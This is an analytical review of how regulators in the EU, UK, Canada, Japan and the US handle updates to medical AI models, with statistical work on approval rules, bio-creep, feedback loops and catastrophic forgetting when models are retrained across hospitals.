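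However, the duty applies only "to the extent required by the intended purpose", which the provider defines. A provider that describes its setting as hospitals in the European Union may be able to comply by using data from a range of European hospitals. A small rural hospital would then have no clear right to expect the data to cover hospitals like it.

Under Article 42(1), authorities must presume that a system complies with Article 10(4) if its provider has trained and tested it on data reflecting the specific setting of its intended use. A company that trains on foreign patients and tests on local ones does not get this presumption, though it can still show compliance in other ways. This creates a slightly odd incentive to train on local data, because the local test is what would reveal a harmful update, and a model trained abroad could do better on that test than one trained on a small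 local sample. The Act also does not define how closely data must match a setting to "reflect" it.

Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from, and to mitigate any that remain. Suppose a sepsis model flags some patients, and doctors order more tests for them. The doctors will then find more sepsis among those patients and may miss cases among the rest. A model retrained on these records will partly learn which patients the earlier model flagged. The requirement again covers only systems that continue to learn, although a locked model retrained every year on the same hospital's records has the same problem.

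Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. The article does not require separate results for each hospital or group of patients. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan, leaving it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. How closely providers examine subgroups may depend on that template.

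Checking how an update performs in different subgroups can be legally difficult in Europe, because data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias when no alternative would work. The 2026 amendments extend this permission, under strict safeguards, to the organisations that use the systems. A hospital could rely on it to compare an update's performance across ethnic groups, but the provision does not require it to.

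### When the Act reaches medical devices

A device containing AI is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, an update from the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes the exceptions as a narrow group of devices that manufacturers may certify themselves.

The requirements for these devices were due to apply from August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028. It also postponed the article that classifies a system as high-risk, so the duties that depend on this classification, including monitoring, do not yet bind device manufacturers.

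Models already on the market before that date get a grace period. The company can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements as long as its design does not change, but a significant design change makes the whole Act apply to it. This gives manufacturers a reason not to update an ageing model. A company whose model has drifted by 2029 could retrain it and face a full assessment, or avoid the assessment by letting the drift continue. The preamble to the original Act treats a "significant change" as essentially the same as a substantial modification, which might let a company retrain under a plan without losing the grace period. But the company would have had no chance to agree such a plan under the Act, because its model was never assessed under it, and it is unclear whether a plan agreed under device law would count.

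Manufacturers tried to keep the Act's requirements from applying directly to devices. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, which includes medical devices, the Act applies alongside the product law. For those in Section B, most of the Act does not apply directly, and legislators are supposed to write matching requirements into the product law instead. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, the industry association MedTech Europe argues for moving devices to Section B. It says a company selling AI software for cancer pathology must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor its product under device law, so a second regulatory route for the AI component would add nothing to patient safety.

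Parliament sided with industry, but the final compromise in May 2026 left devices in Section A. As a smaller concession, it requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where it will limit certain duties because a product law gives equal or better protection. Article 10 is among the articles the Commission can limit, so it could narrow the rule on geographical setting for devices before the rule applies to them.

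The larger question is also still open, because the Commission separately proposed the move to Section B in its December 2025 revision of device law. St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*, describe this move as central to the reforms affecting AI devices. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, opposes changing the current regime and would prefer more guidance on how the two laws fit together.

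MedTech Europe is right that the two laws overlap on clinical evidence, but they overlap much less on training data. EU device law requires evidence about the patients a device is meant for, but it has no equivalent of Article 10(4) on the setting that the training data come from. If devices move to Section B, that rule will still cover them only if legislators copy it into device law.

### Planned changes in EU device law

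Until 2028, device law alone governs updates to medical AI in the EU. Manufacturers deal mainly with notified bodies, independent organisations that member states designate to assess products. If a notified body has certified a device's technical documentation, the manufacturer needs that body's approval for any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 does not provide for change control plans, so a company may have to seek approval each time it retrains its model.

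The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would require notified bodies to separate changes that a manufacturer can make without telling the notified body, changes that it must report but can make without approval, and changes that need approval first. Where appropriate, the notified body and the manufacturer would also agree on a predetermined change control plan.

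Manufacturers might have to wait for the benefit even after the proposal becomes law. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) explains that the clause is in the annex on what notified bodies must do. Each body would therefore have to rewrite its procedures, and often its contracts, before manufacturers benefited. There are 51 notified bodies for medical devices, and the Commission's evaluation found that their practices already differ. Some could easily accept retraining plans that others would refuse.

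The proposal would also reduce outside checks on devices after approval. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would instead carry out periodic reviews. Audits could take place every two years if there are no safety concerns. For the two highest risk classes, manufacturers would update their safety reports in the first year and then every other year. They would have 30 days instead of 15 to report many serious incidents. The Commission estimates that the whole package would save more than €3 billion a year.

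These changes may each be reasonable for a surgical instrument that stays the same for a decade, but they fit less well with software that changes several times a year under a plan. For generative AI, the FDA has raised the possibility of lighter review in return for stronger monitoring. The European proposal would instead allow more changes without individual approval and also loosen some of the later checks.

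The proposal would also change the rules for models that hospitals build themselves. A European hospital can currently make and use its own devices under lighter rules if it does not transfer them to another legal entity. The proposal would allow transfers in the interest of patient safety or public health. A hospital could then share a good sepsis model with a neighbouring hospital that has none. This would often be helpful, but the model would be used in a new population without assessment by a notified body.

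RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely retained the Commission's proposal. Member states adopted their common position on 8 December 2026, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. The association, which represents German testing organisations, warned that the position would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. Some of its members earn money from those checks, but the warning matches the Commission's own summary. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text.

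### The United Kingdom, Canada and Japan

Britain helped to write the five principles but has been slow to put them into law. Its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 contain no scheme for change plans. Instead, a manufacturer asks its approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body, to review significant changes to a certified device or to the quality system behind it. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has proposed voluntary change plans as part of a wider reform. Northern Ireland follows EU device law, so the UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum* on the Commission's proposal discusses how the proposal would affect the differences between the rules in Northern Ireland and Great Britain.

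Britain's position on local populations comes mainly from principles for good machine-learning practice that the MHRA issued with its American and Canadian counterparts in 2021. The principles state that data should represent the intended patient population, but do not specifically mention British patients. Generative AI may need different rules. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* describes British and American officials discussing frameworks better suited to it.

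Canada's national regulator, Health Canada, already reviews change plans as part of the application for a device licence. Its February 2025 guidance on machine-learning devices describes a plan with much the same three parts as the American version. Without a plan, the manufacturer of a device in either of the two highest risk classes must apply to amend its licence before making any change that could reasonably be expected to affect safety or effectiveness. A change outside the plan, or a revision of the plan itself, generally requires the same kind of application.

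Health Canada's guidance is also more explicit about local patients. The manufacturer should consider whether its data suit the Canadian population and Canadian clinical practice, and look at differences by sex, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. This is not a statutory duty, but it gives a reviewer a clear basis for asking a company with only foreign data why the results should hold in Canada.

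Japan wrote a procedure for planned changes into law before either the United States or the EU did. The scheme, IDATEN (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice), took effect in September 2020 and covers medical devices in general, including those that use AI. The Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency reviews the manufacturer's plan, and the health ministry confirms it. The manufacturer can then make the planned change by notifying the authorities, without applying for a new approval. For a change outside the plan, the manufacturer must apply to amend the approval as usual, unless the change is minor.

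The notification is a useful difference from the American system, because Japanese officials at least know about a new version before its release. The scheme has no separate rule about local populations. Reviewers consider them when assessing the evidence, because Japanese regulators have long expected companies with foreign clinical data to explain why the results apply to Japanese patients and medical practice.

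### Cars and consumer decisions

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, governs software updates for vehicles in the EU, Japan and other countries that apply it. A national authority examines the manufacturer's system for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer then assesses each update itself. If the update affects anything covered by the vehicle's official approval, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one.

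The regulation sets strict rules for tracking which software is installed on which vehicles. Identification numbers link approved functions to particular software, and the manufacturer must confirm before release that an update is compatible with the configuration of the vehicles that will receive it. It must also ensure that a failed update leaves the vehicle either on its previous version or in a safe state. These checks cover hardware and software, but not where a driving model's training data came from. An update trained on wide, dry roads could be compatible with every car in a fleet and still perform badly on narrow, icy ones. Hospitals would still benefit from the same kind of record, because comparing an update's effects across sites requires knowing which version each site runs.

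Colorado's 2024 AI law focused instead on discrimination. It covered AI systems that make or strongly influence important decisions about consumers, for example in employment, lending or healthcare. An organisation using such a system had to assess its impact every year and within 90 days of an "intentional and substantial modification", defined as a deliberate change that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Much like the European rules, the law made an exception for changes to systems that continue to learn, if the initial impact assessment had set out those changes in advance.

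No regulator approved the plan under this law, but the state's attorney general could enforce the law afterwards. The trigger would apply to an update that made a model worse for one ethnic group, but not to one that made it equally worse for everybody at a particular hospital. The law also exempted many systems that a federal agency such as the FDA had authorised. In 2025 the legislature postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026 amid pressure to rewrite the law, so companies should check that the 2024 wording is still current.

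### One update under three sets of rules

Suppose a company sells a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. It retrains the model on 100,000 scans from hospitals abroad and wants to release the new version in its home market with the same intended use. The table shows how the rules would apply to this update in each of three home markets.

| | United States | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
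| Who agrees to a plan | The FDA | A notified body, under the AI Act from August 2028 and under device law if the revision passes | The health ministry, after the agency's review |
| Retraining is in the plan and passes its tests | The company documents and releases it | No new assessment under the AI Act; device law may still require approval | The company notifies the authorities and releases it |
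| Retraining is not in a plan | New submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Notified body's approval if it could affect safety or performance; from 2028, also a new assessment if it is a substantial modification | Application to amend the approval, unless the change is minor |
| Rule on local patients | Data should represent the intended use population | From 2028, data must take account of the geographical setting | None in the scheme; reviewers consider whether foreign evidence applies |

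Using foreign training data does not by itself trigger a new review in any of the three jurisdictions. US regulations allow premarket approval based solely on foreign clinical data only if the data are applicable to the US population and US medical practice. But this rule covers applications, and a company with an authorised plan does not file an application for the update.

Which patients are in the test set therefore matters more than which country the training data come from. If the plan requires the company to test each new version on patients from several hospitals in the home market, a version that has become worse for those patients has a fair chance of failing. If the plan lets the company test at other hospitals abroad instead, a new version could pass every test without being tried on any home patients. A reviewer who wants home patients in the test set must require them before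 approving the plan.

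## Statistical theory and simulation: what an approval rule can guarantee

A reviewer of a change control plan has to choose the test patients and agree to a rule for deciding which updates pass. Statisticians have studied such rules with proofs and simulations. In a simulation, researchers know the true performance of every version, so they can count how often a rule lets a worse one through. Nobody can do this in a real hospital, but the results may not apply there if real patients don't satisfy the simulation's assumptions.

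### How acceptable updates add up to a large loss

A common acceptance criterion allows the new version to be worse than a reference version by at most a fixed amount, called the non-inferiority margin. The test needs a margin because no finite sample can prove that two versions are exactly equal. The choice of reference version matters at least as much as the size of the margin.

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% and the margin is 2 points. If the company compares each update with the version before it, sensitivity can fall to 88%, then 86%, 84%, 82% and 80%. All five updates pass, but the last version misses twice as many ill patients as the original did. If the company compares each update with the original instead, sensitivity cannot fall below 88%, however many updates there are.

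Comparing updates only with the original creates a different problem, because later updates can undo earlier gains. Suppose the first few updates raise sensitivity to 95%. A version with 88% would still pass, although it misses more than twice as many patients as the one it replaces. The FDA's comparison with both versions rules out a sudden fall from 95% to 88%, but not a gradual one through 93%, 91% and 89%. To prevent that, the company would also have to compare each update with the best earlier version.

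These figures assume that the tests measure performance perfectly. Real tests are sometimes wrong, and their errors also accumulate. If a test has a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable update, and a company submits ten such updates, each tested on new patients, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

Drug researchers call this gradual loss "bio-creep". It can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one. Soon after the FDA's first discussion paper on change plans, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) applied the idea to medical AI in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They argue that the risk is greater for software than for drugs because companies can change software easily and quickly.

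### Six approval policies compared

In their set-up, a manufacturer proposes a new version at each time point, which may be better or worse than the current one. An automatic policy tests it on newly collected patient data and decides whether to approve it. A version is acceptable if it is at most 5 points worse than the reference on both sensitivity and specificity, and better on at least one of them.

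Requiring each update to improve at least one measure does not prevent bio-creep. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse switched with each update. Every update was acceptable, but after each pair of updates both measures had fallen by 1.25 points. In a second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 time points, then alternated between ten time points of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average final sensitivity over 50 runs; specificity was almost the same.

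| Policy | Final sensitivity when proposals slowly worsen | Final sensitivity when proposals improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | Omitted, because the model would become useless | 71.1% |
| Test against the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Test against the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Limit the number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Limit the ratio of bad approvals to proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

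Testing each update against the latest version failed in the first simulation, where the policy approved about nine updates and performance fell by about 7 points on each measure. Testing against the original version failed in the second simulation because almost any proposal could beat the original once the model had improved. That policy approved about 42 updates, and performance rose and fell with the proposals. Both policies limit the error in a single test to 5%, but neither limits it over a series of tests.

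The last two policies do limit it over a series. Both count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. One policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in any window of 15 time points. Each round of testing uses part of this 0.2, and that part becomes available again once the round has left the window. A new version must pass against every earlier approved version, starting with the oldest, and testing stops at the first failure. The other policy divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of proven improvements, and keeps this ratio below 0.2. A company that keeps demonstrating improvements can therefore get updates approved more easily.

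Testing updates before approval delays the good ones. In another simulation, the company retrained its model on a growing dataset, so most updates were improvements. Average sensitivity over the whole period was 92.2% with no test, 84.0% with a test against the latest version, and 82.5% with the limit on the number of bad approvals. Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies do not substantially reduce the ability to approve good updates. This is fair in comparison with the simpler tests, but here both kinds of testing lowered average sensitivity by at least 8 percentage points. The simulation probably exaggerates the loss for a marketed device, because the initial model was trained on only about 20 patients, so quick updates could improve it much more.

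These policies also cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. The researchers suggest that experts might carry out a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy. A regulator could achieve this by giving each change control plan an expiry date.

### Testing repeatedly on the same patients

The bio-creep policies use new patients for their tests, but collecting data from patients with reliable diagnoses is expensive, so a company may want to test every update on the same sequestered set. Even if the developers never see the data, they learn something about it from each test result. Some versions score well only because they happen to suit those patients. If the developers build on these versions, they gradually fit the model to the test set, and each later pass is weaker evidence of a real improvement.

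*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), a paper with four FDA employees among its six authors, simulated an extreme case in which the initial model was the best possible, so every change would make it worse. The simulated developer had 50 attempts on a test set of 100 cases, and changed the weights on irrelevant variables, continuing in any direction that passed. With an ordinary 10% significance level for each test, at least one inferior version passed in 75% of runs.

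The tests also gave a false impression of progress. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. By the end, the AUC had risen by at least 0.02 according to the tests, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. This developer was trying to exploit the test set, so the 75% is not an estimate for an ordinary company.

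The proposed solution is to tell the developer only whether each update passed. This limits how much the developer can learn and lets the statistician count every path the development might take. Each result splits the path in two, so a series of 15 updates has 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible tests. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by that number, which lowers a 10% threshold to about 0.0003%, and many good updates would then fail.

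The paper's own methods are less strict. When an update passes, they transfer its share of the permitted error to later tests. They also account for the fact that successive versions are similar and so tend to make the same mistakes. In the most powerful method, the developer specifies an exact retraining procedure in advance, and real updates pass more easily if they stay close to what that procedure would have produced. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 attempts, an average of two updates passed under the standard correction and the final AUC was 0.75, compared with 5.5 updates and 0.80 under this method. The methods ranked in the same order on real intensive-care records from the eICU dataset, but the differences were smaller.

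These methods guarantee that the chance of approving any unacceptable update in the series is at most 10%. The guarantee requires the company to set the number of tests in advance and learn nothing beyond pass or fail. The second condition conflicts with transparency, because the FDA recommends that companies summarise the evidence for each update in the labelling, which reveals more than whether it passed. The test patients must also be an independent random sample of the population in which the model will be used.

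### The population behind the guarantee

These guarantees apply only to the population that the test patients represent. Even a much stricter threshold does not extend them to hospitals unlike those that supplied the patients.

Including a hospital in the test set is not enough either, because the guarantee usually applies to average performance. If Hospital B supplies 5% of the ill patients in the test set, sensitivity there could fall from 90% to 50% without breaching a 2-point margin for overall sensitivity.

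Populations also change over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier methods against bio-creep control errors only if the patients come from the same distribution throughout. The bio-creep study had simulated performance that rose and fell over time. The error rate hardly changed if the better version stayed better throughout, but when the ranking of the versions kept changing, the policy approved updates that looked good only at the time of the test. Final sensitivity in that case averaged 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the ranking is reasonably stable before using their policies. It would be sensible to check this between hospitals too, since the better version at Hospital A may be the worse one at Hospital B.

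A guarantee also covers only the performance measure that the rule tests. A rule that tested only the AUC would not detect a loss of calibration like the one in the kidney-injury models that Guan and colleagues reviewed.

### How many patients a subgroup test needs

The obvious solution to misleading averages is to test each hospital or group separately. Whether this is feasible depends mostly on the number of ill patients. By the normal approximation, the number needed to show that sensitivity is not below some minimum is

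n = (z₁ + z₂)² · p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the true sensitivity and d is its distance from the minimum. The value z₁ depends on how often the test may wrongly pass a model whose sensitivity is only at the minimum, and z₂ depends on how often a good model should pass. For a one-sided error of 5% and a power of 80%, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.842.

If the true sensitivity is 90% and the minimum is 85%, then n = 6.18 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 223 ill patients. Suppose the subgroup makes up 5% of all patients and 2% of its members have the disease. Only one patient in 1,000 then counts towards the total, so the company would need about 223,000 patients. The number depends heavily on the distance to the minimum:

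| Minimum sensitivity | Ill patients needed | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1,392 | 1,392,000 |
| 85% | 223 | 223,000 |
| 80% | 56 | 56,000 |

Hospital B, where 2% of patients have the disease, would need about 11,150 patients of its own for the 85% test.

Sensitivity depends only on ill patients, so a company can search hospital archives for people with a confirmed diagnosis instead of waiting for 223,000 patients to arrive. But the archives may lack the mild or atypical cases that doctors missed.

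It can also run the old and new versions on the same patients. If the versions are equally sensitive and disagree on 5% of ill patients, about 124 ill patients are enough to show that the new version's sensitivity is not 5 percentage points lower. This comparison detects harm from the update but would not show whether the old version already worked badly for the group.

A rule that requires an update to pass a test in every small subgroup will block many good updates, including some that would have helped those groups. If an update works well in five groups and each test has 80% power, the update will pass all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, if the tests are independent). Raising the chance of passing all five to 80% would take about 406 ill patients in each group instead of 223.

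### What pooling, wider margins and borrowing give up

Pooling patients from several hospitals is the simplest way to reach the required number. Twelve hospitals with 20 ill patients each have 240 together, enough for the 85% test. But if sensitivity is 90% at eleven of them and 60% at the twelfth, the pooled figure is 87.5%, still above the minimum. Pooling works well for a group whose members are similar everywhere, such as patients scanned on one make of machine, but it cannot show that the update is safe at each hospital.

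A wider margin makes the test easier by allowing more harm. Lowering the minimum sensitivity from 85% to 80% cuts the number of ill patients the test needs from 223 to 56, but a model at the new minimum misses 20 of every 100 ill patients, twice as many as a model with 90% sensitivity. A company may have no better option for a rare disease, but the margin should still reflect how much harm doctors and patients would accept, not how many patients the company could find.

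Bayesian borrowing is a compromise between separate and pooled tests. The statistician assumes that the subgroup probably resembles other patients and uses the other patients' results as a starting point. Suppose the model catches 14 of 20 ill patients in a subgroup (70%) and 90% of ill patients elsewhere. If the statistician gives the outside evidence the weight of 100 ill patients, the combined estimate for the subgroup is (90 + 14) / 120, or about 87%, which is above the 85% minimum even though the model may be failing in that subgroup.

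More flexible methods borrow less when the groups appear to differ. With only 20 patients, however, it is hard to tell how much the groups differ, so the result depends largely on the initial assumption. Borrowing is reasonable when there is independent evidence that the groups are similar, but much harder to justify when the purpose of the test is to find out whether they are.

### When a model changes its own training data

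All of these tests treat the recorded outcome as the correct answer. A model that influences treatment can undermine this assumption by changing the outcomes its successor learns from. The EU AI Act requires providers to reduce such feedback loops.

Suppose patients with a certain pattern of results have a 40% risk of dying. A deployed model flags them, staff treat them more intensively, and their risk falls to 20%. A new model trained on these records predicts a 20% risk for that pattern. If it replaces the old model, staff may stop giving the extra treatment, and the risk will return to 40%. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) show mathematically that replacing a score that already drives treatment leads to miscalibration.

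The same mechanism can cause errors when a model is updated with one hospital's records and used at another. If the records come from Hospital A, where staff respond to every alarm, the new model will predict a 20% risk at Hospital B too. If Hospital B has no team to provide the extra treatment, its patients still face a 40% risk, even when they are identical to Hospital A's.

A model's mistakes can also become self-fulfilling. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that wrongly predicts that a patient will die. Doctors who trust it give palliative care instead of treatment, the patient dies, and the prediction looks correct in the record. The researchers simulated this using 31,269 intensive-care stays from a Boston hospital, where about 10% of the patients died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated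 doctor trusted it, the researchers changed the recorded outcome from survival to death. They then retrained the model on the altered records.

With complete trust, the false positive rate (the share of survivors for whom the model predicted death) kept rising from an initial 20% as the updates continued. In a logistic regression model, the AUC stayed stable because predicted risks rose but the ranking of patients changed little. The researchers reset the decision threshold after every update to hold the false positive rate at 20%, but this failed because the records they used to set the threshold contained false deaths.

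In the simulation, the feedback also reversed some of the usual advice about updating. A model retrained every year did worse than one that was never updated, although it did better when there was no feedback. Retraining only on the most recent year, which earlier researchers had favoured after a hospital changed its record system, was among the worst options. The damage was slower when doctors trusted the model less. Adam and colleagues describe their work as a worst-case analysis, and few hospitals would let a model's output so completely determine who receives palliative care.

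A follow-up paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), explains why ordinary checks can miss the problem. Hospitals often begin with a silent trial, in which doctors do not see the model's predictions, so the predictions cannot affect treatment and no feedback occurs. Once the model is in use, its performance may appear stable or even improved when measured against recorded outcomes. An acceptance test that uses those outcomes could then approve a harmful update. It could also reject a good one, because if staff respond to a correct alarm and save the patient, the record makes the alarm look false.

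### How large is the effect?

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a model succeeds in preventing deaths. They criticised earlier work on feedback for assuming unrealistic levels of neglect and rigid obedience to wrong predictions. They ran their simulation on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. To study retraining, they divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one, and simulated its use in the next by changing some deaths to survivals. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process. They varied the share of correct alarms that prevented a death from 5% to 75%, and set the threshold to give 90% sensitivity after each update.

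Even at the lowest rate, a single retraining reduced the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 44% to 27% in the Boston data. The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% in relative terms after one retraining. The fall from 44% to 27% is a relative loss of 39%.

The cause of such a large drop is not entirely clear. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 60% when the model had no effect on patients, 48% when 5% of correct alarms prevented a death, and 41% when 50% did. The first few prevented deaths thus appear to have lowered specificity more than a much larger number of additional ones. Part of the initial drop may come from another assumption, the same at every rate of prevented deaths, that 1% of patients whom the model correctly classed as low-risk would die because staff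 gave them less attention.

A model can also damage the training data for a different model. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that used one model to prevent acute kidney injury and later built another to predict death. Since kidney injury can lead to death, the first model's successes changed the outcomes the second learned from. The second model's specificity fell from 63% to between 54% and 58%, depending on how effective the first had been. A company could therefore unknowingly train an update on records that another company's product has altered.

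The researchers tried excluding patients whose treatment the model had influenced, and alternatively recording that influence as an extra input. Neither fully restored performance. They found no updating method that worked in every setting. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), they advised developers to simulate the updating strategy for each model at each site. Models that diagnose an existing condition, such as pneumonia on an X-ray, are less vulnerable than those that predict a future event, such as death, because treatment cannot change what the patient already had.

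A later study, by a team that included two researchers from the earlier worst-case simulations, used data from a working system and found a much smaller effect. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) examined CHARTwatch, which has predicted the deterioration of ward patients at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020. They followed 100 consecutive alerts with surveys and chart reviews to estimate how often an alert prevented a bad outcome, then used the results to simulate retraining. The simulation matched the real system best when about 10% of alerts prevented a bad outcome. At that rate, the resulting contamination reduced the AUC by less than 2% at each retraining.

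This is reassuring for a single update, but the losses added up over time, much as they do in bio-creep. The estimate also comes from one hospital, and a hospital where alerts prevent more deaths would have more contaminated records. Colacci and colleagues found that it may help to remove patients who triggered an alert but had no bad outcome. This removes patients the alert saved, but also those who were never going to deteriorate. The only patients with alerts who remain are those with bad outcomes, so a model retrained on these records could overestimate the risk for similar patients.

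## Experiments on retraining and transfer between hospitals

Researchers can test the assumptions behind such simulations by replaying real patients' records. They train a model on one hospital's past patients, update it with data from another hospital, and score each version on patients whose outcomes they already know. This is cheap and safe, and it directly shows whether an update would have made the predictions worse. But no doctor saw the predictions, so a replay cannot show how staff would have reacted to the new version or whether it would have changed patients' outcomes.

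### Transfers among seven Toronto hospitals

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at five academic and two community hospitals in Toronto between 2010 and 2020. Every day, their model used 91 inputs, such as laboratory results, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

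A model trained at the academic hospitals also worked at the community hospitals, but a model trained at the community hospitals performed worse at the academic ones. For patients aged 65 or over, the AUC fell by 0.05. For younger patients, the AUC rose by 0.07, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many alarms are correct, fell by 0.26. The researchers suggest that the community hospitals' larger share of nursing-home patients may explain the difference. A company that tested only the transfer from academic to community hospitals could wrongly conclude that the two kinds of hospital were interchangeable.

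Training on all seven hospitals together raised the AUC by an average of 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Training only on community patients raised it by 0.05 at community hospitals, but the difference between the two gains is too small to settle which approach is better. The researchers also tried fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on new data. As they added more community patients, the model became steadily worse at the academic hospitals, a risk for any company that sends the same update to everyone.

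Fine-tuning separately for each type of hospital helped everywhere except at one academic hospital, which did best when the researchers left out another academic hospital's data. These two hospitals differed most in their share of a diagnostic group of mainly palliative patients. "Academic" was therefore too crude a category for choosing training data, and a change control plan that sorts hospitals this way could lead to the same mistake.

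The team then replayed the period from March 2019 to August 2020, which includes the first wave of COVID-19. The simulated system retrained the model when a statistical test detected a difference between recent and earlier patients. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or leaving the model locked during the pandemic. The best version retrained the model on the previous 60 days of data.

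The paper reports a gain of 0.44 in AUC over the locked model, which is hard to believe. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, so the locked model must have scored 0.56 or less. Yet the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main diagnostic groups, and the gains from combining hospitals were about a tenth as large. The figure may be a misprint. It is more credible that retraining improved performance, although the researchers appear to have chosen the retraining settings on the same months in which they measured the gain, which would exaggerate it.

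Subasri and colleagues say such improvements could prevent the misclassification of thousands of patients. But a correct prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it, and no one acted on the model's predictions in the replay. The replay also leaves out feedback loops, because the model never influenced the records it learned from. The researchers call for prospective validation.

### Catastrophic forgetting

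The performance losses at the academic hospitals are an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets worse on old data as it improves on new data. Training changes the model's weights to reduce errors on patients in the current dataset. If the old hospital's patients are no longer in that dataset, nothing stops the changes from increasing errors on them.

The losses can be very large. In *Stable-Drift*, Theofilou, Thota and colleagues (2025) trained models to detect COVID-19 on chest CT scans from 1,769 patients at one hospital, then updated them with scans from 2,866 patients at another. About 60% of the patients at the old hospital had COVID-19, compared with about 10% at the new one. The table shows the share of patients that their best-performing type of model classified correctly.

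| Version | Old hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 94.2% | 88.2% |
| Fine-tuned only on the new hospital | 51.8% | 95.3% |
| Fine-tuned with randomly chosen old scans | 92.2% | 90.7% |
| Fine-tuned with specially selected old scans | 92.5% | 93.8% |

After plain fine-tuning, the model was less accurate at the old hospital than a program that called every patient infected, which would have been right about 60% of the time. At the new hospital, 395 of the 448 test patients did not have COVID-19, so a program that called everyone uninfected would have been right 88.2% of the time, the same as the model before the update. An acceptance test based on accuracy alone could therefore pass a model that finds hardly any cases there.

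ResNet-50, an older type of model, got worse at both hospitals after plain fine-tuning. At the new hospital, the share of patients it classified correctly fell from 88.7% to 69.9%. But each scan consists of many images, and the share of images it classified correctly rose from 82.6% to 90.4%. A company that scored the update only by image would have seen an improvement and missed the serious loss in accuracy by patient.

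The last two rows of the table show the most common remedy, replay, which mixes old cases with the new ones during retraining. The researchers kept 30,000 images, about a tenth of the old hospital's training set, and favoured those that the model represented very differently after a trial round of fine-tuning. At the old hospital, this method did better than random selection by only about one patient, so most of the protection came from keeping old cases, not from how they were chosen.

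Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is an alternative that discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for the old data. During retraining, the algorithm minimises

error on new data + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is a weight's value before the update, θᵢ is its value during the update, and Fᵢ estimates how important the weight was for the old patients. A larger λ preserves more of what the model learned from the old patients but limits how much it can learn from the new data.

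King, Krueger and colleagues (2026) compared the two remedies in *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability*. They trained models on records of more than 50,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, then retrained them for each of four US regions using a dataset of more than 200,000 stays. They averaged each score over the Boston patients and the new region's patients.

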